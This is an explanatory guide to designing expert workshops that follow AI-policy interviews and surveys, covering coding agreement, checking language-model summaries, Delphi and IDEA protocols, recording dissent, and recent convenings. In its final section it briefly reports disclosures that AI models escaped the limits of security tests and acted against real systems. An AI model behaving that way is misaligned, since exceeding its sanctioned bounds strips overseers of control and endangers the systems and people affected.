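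Researchers can also ask questions that are harder to answer just for effect. If someone says in confidence that training should stop, researchers can ask which training runs should stop, who would enforce this, what evidence would justify restarting and what the person's own team would do the next morning. Someone who has believed this for a year will usually have thought about some of these points, while someone who is venting or trying to impress will often retreat to a milder position. Researchers should record both the first answer and the retreat. These questions test how well someone has thought about a view, which is related to sincerity but not the same, since a skilled lobbyist could answer all of them about a position they don't hold.

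## Building a workshop on interviews or survey answers

Interviews and surveys collect opinions one person at a time, so an expert whose argument rests on a mistake may never hear from a colleague who could correct it. A follow-up workshop can correct such mistakes, but it can also lead participants to agree with whoever speaks first. Which of these happens depends a lot on how the organisers prepare.

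### From transcripts to a list of proposals

An editor can copy out every passage in which an expert proposes something and label it with the interview's code number before deciding which passages make the same proposal. If someone later questions the entry "license large training runs", the team can find the six passages grouped under it and separate them again.

Deciding what counts as the same proposal is harder than it looks. To test their rules, two editors can independently judge 100 pairs of passages. Suppose both call 10 pairs the same and 78 different, and they disagree on 12, with each editor calling six of those the same. They agree on 88% of pairs, but most pairs are obviously different. Since each editor called 16% of pairs the same, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.16² + 0.84² = 73.1%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most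 that was possible:

(0.88 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.55

A score of 1 would be perfect, so these editors need clearer rules before they merge anything.

Merging also hides how many suggestions the experts made. The 208 Peregrine proposals average about 4.3 per interview. But suppose 20 experts made each of ten proposals, and one expert made each of the other 198. The interviews would then contain 398 suggestions, or about eight per expert. A list without counts presents an idea from one expert the same way as an idea from 20. If the editor has kept the code numbers, adding the counts takes an afternoon.

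The list should label these counts precisely, for example "raised without prompting by 20 of 48", so that nobody mistakes them for levels of support. To measure support, the team has to show all the experts the same list and ask how much they support each item.

### Summaries written with language models

Many teams now use a language model for part of this work. MIT's Delphi study and the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders both used summaries written with one. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The survey's 111 respondents, mostly current and former US officials, wrote more than 1,000 answers to open questions. Language models helped the team identify key points, recurring themes and disagreements. Team members then read the full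 text to check and refine the results.

Reading every answer is a strong safeguard, but someone who has already seen a model's list of themes will tend to find those themes in the text. One person should therefore write down the main points of at least a sample of the answers before seeing the list.

A model summarizing the transcripts may omit an idea that only one person had, soften "stop training" to "strengthen oversight", or report agreement between people who meant different things. The summary will read just as smoothly in each case. To look for omissions, a reviewer can pick 60 proposals at random from the transcripts and check whether the summary includes them. If the model dropped 5% of all proposals, the chance of catching at least one omission is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. To look for distortions, the reviewer can compare each sentence of the summary with the passages it is based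 on. The team can also run the model again with the transcripts in a different order. If a proposal appears in only one version, a person should decide whether it belongs.

Vague descriptions of how many respondents agreed also need checking. IST's report describes "near-universal agreement" that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress, and "broad agreement" that a lack of in-house expertise makes the government dependent on vendors. All the open questions were optional, so even near-universal agreement covers only the people who chose to answer. The report illustrates disagreement by quoting one respondent who thought leaders had focused too much on risk and another who saw AI becoming dangerous sooner. The two quotations would look the same whether respondents were evenly divided or split 95 to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did, where they thought it appropriate,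 count how many people used a line of reasoning. A workshop would benefit from such counts for every theme.

Using a commercial model also gives another company access to the transcripts, so the team should tell interviewees beforehand which tool it will use or run a model on its own computers.

### Checking the list and preparing the meeting

The team can send each interviewee the proposals drawn from their interview and ask whether the wording is right and whether anything is missing. Suppose 30 of 48 reply and 12 of them correct something. If the other 18 sets of proposals need correcting at the same rate, about seven of them contain an unreported mistake, so the team should check all 18 against the transcripts. It should also keep the original wording to compare with the corrections. If most corrections make a proposal milder, the experts may be retreating from what they said rather than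 fixing the editor's mistakes.

Organisers should invite at least one person who can defend each contested proposal and at least one who can attack it. If nobody who favours licensing comes, for example, participants will hear only objections, and support for licensing will probably fall whatever its merits. Former interviewees are useful because they can explain what they meant, but they will tend to favour their own ideas, so organisers can ask them not to vote on those ideas.

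A list of 208 proposals is too long for a group to discuss, since going through it once at two minutes each would take almost seven hours. The organisers can instead ask each of 25 attendees to rate 50 randomly chosen proposals before the meeting, which gives about six ratings per proposal. They can then put the proposals with the highest average ratings on the agenda, along with those on which the ratings differ most. If they used only the averages, a proposal to halt training that three people rated 5 and three rated 1 would lose its place to one that everyone rated 4.

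The material sent in advance should explain each proposal at the same length, with the best argument on each side. It's better to leave out how many experts raised each idea until attendees have given their own ratings, since knowing that 20 of 48 experts raised an idea makes it hard to judge independently. Organisers can also easily give each attendee the proposals in a different order, so that the order doesn't skew the overall ratings. IST's survey did not randomise the order of its answer options, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the answers.

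### Private judgements before discussion

Attendees should write down their judgements before anyone speaks because averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 25 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.3. If a persuasive early speaker raises the correlation to 0.5, it falls to 1.9. Discussion may still be worthwhile, because it can reduce the size of each person's error. But if the organisers have no private answers from before the discussion, they can't tell what it did.

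Three established procedures combine private judgement with discussion in different ways.

The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described in 1971, suits a single meeting. Participants first write down ideas in silence. A facilitator then goes round the table, writing one idea from each person on a board, and repeats this until nobody has any left. The group discusses the ideas in order, mainly to clarify them, and participants privately rank their favourites. Proposals from earlier interviews can go on the board first, but the silent writing is still useful because it may produce ideas that didn't come up in the interviews.

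The facilitator usually turns the ranks into points, such as five for a first choice and one for a fifth, and adds them up. Very different patterns of support can produce the same total. If four of ten people rank licensing first and nobody else lists it, it gets 20 points. Incident reporting also gets 20 if all ten people rank it fourth. The points also don't show opposition, so licensing gets the same total whether the other six merely prefer other proposals or think it would be a disaster. A separate vote on which proposals people would actively oppose shows the difference.

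Participants in a Delphi study never need to meet, so it is essential that they read each other's reasons between rounds. Someone who sees only that the median is 10% can do little except move towards it or ignore it, but they may learn something from reading why another participant answered 40%. Organisers should end the rounds once answers stop changing, even if people still disagree. If they continue until the answers converge, some participants will probably give in out of boredom.

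People who drop out can make a Delphi study look as if it has reached agreement. Suppose 10 of 50 participants favour a halt in the first round. If six of those 10 leave, support falls from 20% to 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should therefore measure changes only among people who completed every round.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is designed for numerical estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set it out in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018). It works as follows:

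1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, along with their confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates under code names.
3. The experts discuss why the estimates differ, what evidence they have and whether they read the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
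4. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator has to put their ranges on a common scale. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a regulator would detect 40% of unlicensed training runs, and the expert is 60% confident that the true figure is between 20% and 60%. To convert this to a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60. The distance grows from 20 points to 30, so the new range is 10% to 70%. This method crudely assumes that a range's width grows in proportion to the confidence level, but without some conversion, a cautious expert's wide range would look less informative than a bold expert's narrow one.

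For most projects on AI interventions, the nominal group technique is enough to shorten a list of proposals. The IDEA protocol is worth the extra work for the few proposals where a funder or minister needs a numerical estimate. A Delphi study works best when participants live far apart or when some of them have power over others.

### Whether discussion improves judgement

Experts' answers can move closer together without becoming more accurate. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 70. Before talking, they answer 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Afterwards, they answer 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54. The average is still 50, which is 20 too low, but the narrower spread makes the group look much surer.

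Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured procedures. Delphi's record is reasonably good, but many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers, so the review gives only indirect support for using Delphi on AI interventions.

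The Forecasting Research Institute has tested long discussions about AI risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts over several months, first alone and then in teams. They could earn money by writing arguments that persuaded others, but few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

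The institute then tried a smaller group with stronger disagreements. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them discuss the subject for eight weeks in 2023. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
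| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said the arguments they heard in the project were not why they changed their views. A four-day workshop is therefore unlikely to settle a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. If attendees who started so far apart agree after an afternoon, politeness or fatigue is a more likely explanation than new evidence. However, the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, many of whom had thought about the question for years. Attendees may change their minds more easily about a proposal they first read about a week earlier.

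The eight weeks did clarify what the two groups disagreed about. When the researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous. That is useful to a funder, because work that takes 20 years to produce results looks more worthwhile to a sceptic who expects the danger late than to someone who expects it within five years.

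The project also shows how hard it is to write a question that both sides accept. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an extreme, lasting collapse, such as a population below one million for a million years, and had checked this definition with some of the concerned participants. One critic later objected that AI systems could take control of the world while leaving many people alive and the economy growing. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. But the groups were also far apart when asked about the chance of more than 60% of humans dying within five years, with medians of 32% and 1%, so the definition probably doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

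### Voting again and recording dissent

After the discussion, attendees should vote privately on exactly the same questions as before. If they mark both ballots with a code word that only they know, the organisers can match the two without learning anyone's name, and see how many people changed their votes in each direction. Support for licensing could rise from 12 to 17 of 25 attendees because five people were persuaded, or because nine moved towards it and four moved away. In the second case, the discussion raised a serious objection that the organisers would miss if they compared only the totals.

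The second ballot can also ask people who changed their answer which fact or argument persuaded them. If most of them mention the same new information, such as a test showing that a regulator could detect unlicensed training, the group has probably learned something. If nobody can name anything, they may only have followed the majority. Organisers can add a few questions whose answers will be known within months, such as how a forthcoming model will score on a safety test, and later check whether the second answers were more accurate than the first.

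The report should print the full distribution of votes, because an average may hide two opposing camps. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six areas of technology, and the averages were fairly even. They checked whether strong opposite preferences were cancelling out, and found that most people had spread their points widely.

If a vote splits 18 to 5 with two abstentions, the report should also include the five dissenters' reasons. The dissenters should write these themselves, because a member of the majority will tend to summarise the weakest version of their case. If only one person dissents, everyone at the meeting may guess who it was, so the organisers should ask that person's permission before printing the reasons. To check whether the report records enough dissent, the organisers can list every proposal that at least a quarter of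 attendees opposed in the private vote, then see whether the report describes any of them as agreed without mentioning an objection.

### What recent meetings did with contested options

Four recent projects used quite different tests for what went into their reports.

| Project | Earlier work | Participants | Attribution | Test for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST survey and convening, 2026 | Interviews, simulation exercises and working groups | 111 in the survey | Confidential | Share of respondents, with separate lists of agreement and disagreement |
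| Athens Roundtable on red lines, December 2025 | A public campaign for red lines | 76 | Chatham House Rule | "Notable support" |
| Athens Roundtable on incidents, December 2025 | An expert workshop three weeks earlier | 36 | Chatham House Rule | "Notable support" |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | The 2025 edition and other research agendas | More than 100 | Contributors named | "Broad consensus" |

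By reporting percentages, IST preserved contested options. Of its respondents, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, while 56% supported banning lethal autonomy without human authorisation and 52% supported a red line against AI in mass surveillance. A meeting that kept only points of agreement would have dropped the last two. IST presented the results at a public launch on 2 September, according to its event announcement, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security* (Verma and Karlen, 2026) reports that IST later gathered experts from those groups to examine the results and discuss what to do next. The advantage of publishing first is that nobody at the later meeting could remove an awkward figure. But attendees who know the figures can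 no longer give an independent first judgement. They may also differ from the respondents, 87% of whom had worked for the US government, so a different opinion at the meeting wouldn't show that anyone had been persuaded.

The two Athens Roundtable sessions took place behind closed doors in London. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, transcribed and anonymised them, then analysed them using the software platform deliberAIde. Transcripts make it possible to check a summary against what people said. But Federal Reserve officials spoke less freely once they knew the public would read theirs, so participants should know who can read the transcript and when the organisers will delete it.

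The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the report on the first session, records radical proposals alongside the objections to them. For example, it includes a proposal for an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time, with the objections that any limit looks arbitrary because AI already helps to improve AI, and that a universal rule would need cooperation between the United States and China. This is much more useful to a policymaker than leaving the ban out. But where the report describes "notable support", it could mean 12 of the 76 participants or 60. The Future Society had also helped to launch the campaign for red lines, and the session asked people to name risks that should never be permitted. Someone who thought red lines were a bad idea in general would have found it hard to say so in reply.

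The report on the other session, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, states in a heading that whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive "is contested". It also separates participants' dispute over what counts as an AI incident into three parts, which are whether to include near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and gradual effects such as job losses. A government drafting a reporting law could put each to a separate vote. The report recommends compulsory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary reporting for near misses, and readers can see that this is a compromise on a disputed point.

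The Singapore Consensus began as a draft that combined research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other agendas. The writers sent it to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending the meeting of 18–19 May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Singapore AISI lists the contributors by name. The contributors, who all took part as individuals, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes.

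If employees of rival American and Chinese companies can put their names to a research priority, companies and governments in both countries are more likely to accept it. But this process is a poor way to find out whether any of them privately favour a halt, because one firm objection may be enough to remove a sentence and everyone's employer can read the list of names. The report reduces this problem by excluding research on AI policy, though some contested policies still appear indirectly, as research that would make them possible. For example, it recommends work on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. A treaty limiting training runs would need something like this, but contributors can support the research without taking a position on the treaty.

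A document like this can also change from year to year. The 2025 edition had three main research areas, and the 2026 edition added a fourth, on making society more resilient, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Organisers who want both a text everyone can accept and a record of what experts think could hold a private vote on all the proposals, including those left out of the final draft, and publish the totals in an appendix.

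### When to hold the workshop

Holding a workshop while a survey is still open can influence the remaining answers. Schuett and colleagues took this risk with their online workshop in 2023. Suppose 60 people answer a survey, 15 of them after attending a workshop. If the discussion persuades five of those 15 to support licensing, the published support rises by about eight percentage points, and readers would assume the figure reflects 60 independent opinions.

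Comparing early and late answers is only a limited check on whether the workshop influenced the survey, because people who answer late often differ from those who answer early. Lab staff, for example, may need weeks to get permission to respond. If 40% of early respondents and 55% of late ones support licensing, the workshop may have caused the difference, or the late respondents may already have held that opinion. Closing the survey before the workshop avoids this problem. If the organisers need the workshop to attract respondents, they can admit only people who have already submitted their answers. They should also avoid circulating a summary of the discussion until the survey closes, because people who didn't attend could read it before answering.

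Waiting too long causes a different problem, because events can change experts' views before they meet. IST's survey closed on 15 July 2026. In the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped the limits of security tests and acted against real systems. In the survey, 26% of respondents had said that it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect such behaviour, intervene and restore safe operation. Among experts who met in the autumn, that share might be much higher even before any discussion. When weeks or months have passed since the survey, organisers should repeat the most important questions on a private ballot at the start of the meeting. Among attendees who also took the survey, any change between the survey and that ballot can't be due to the workshop.
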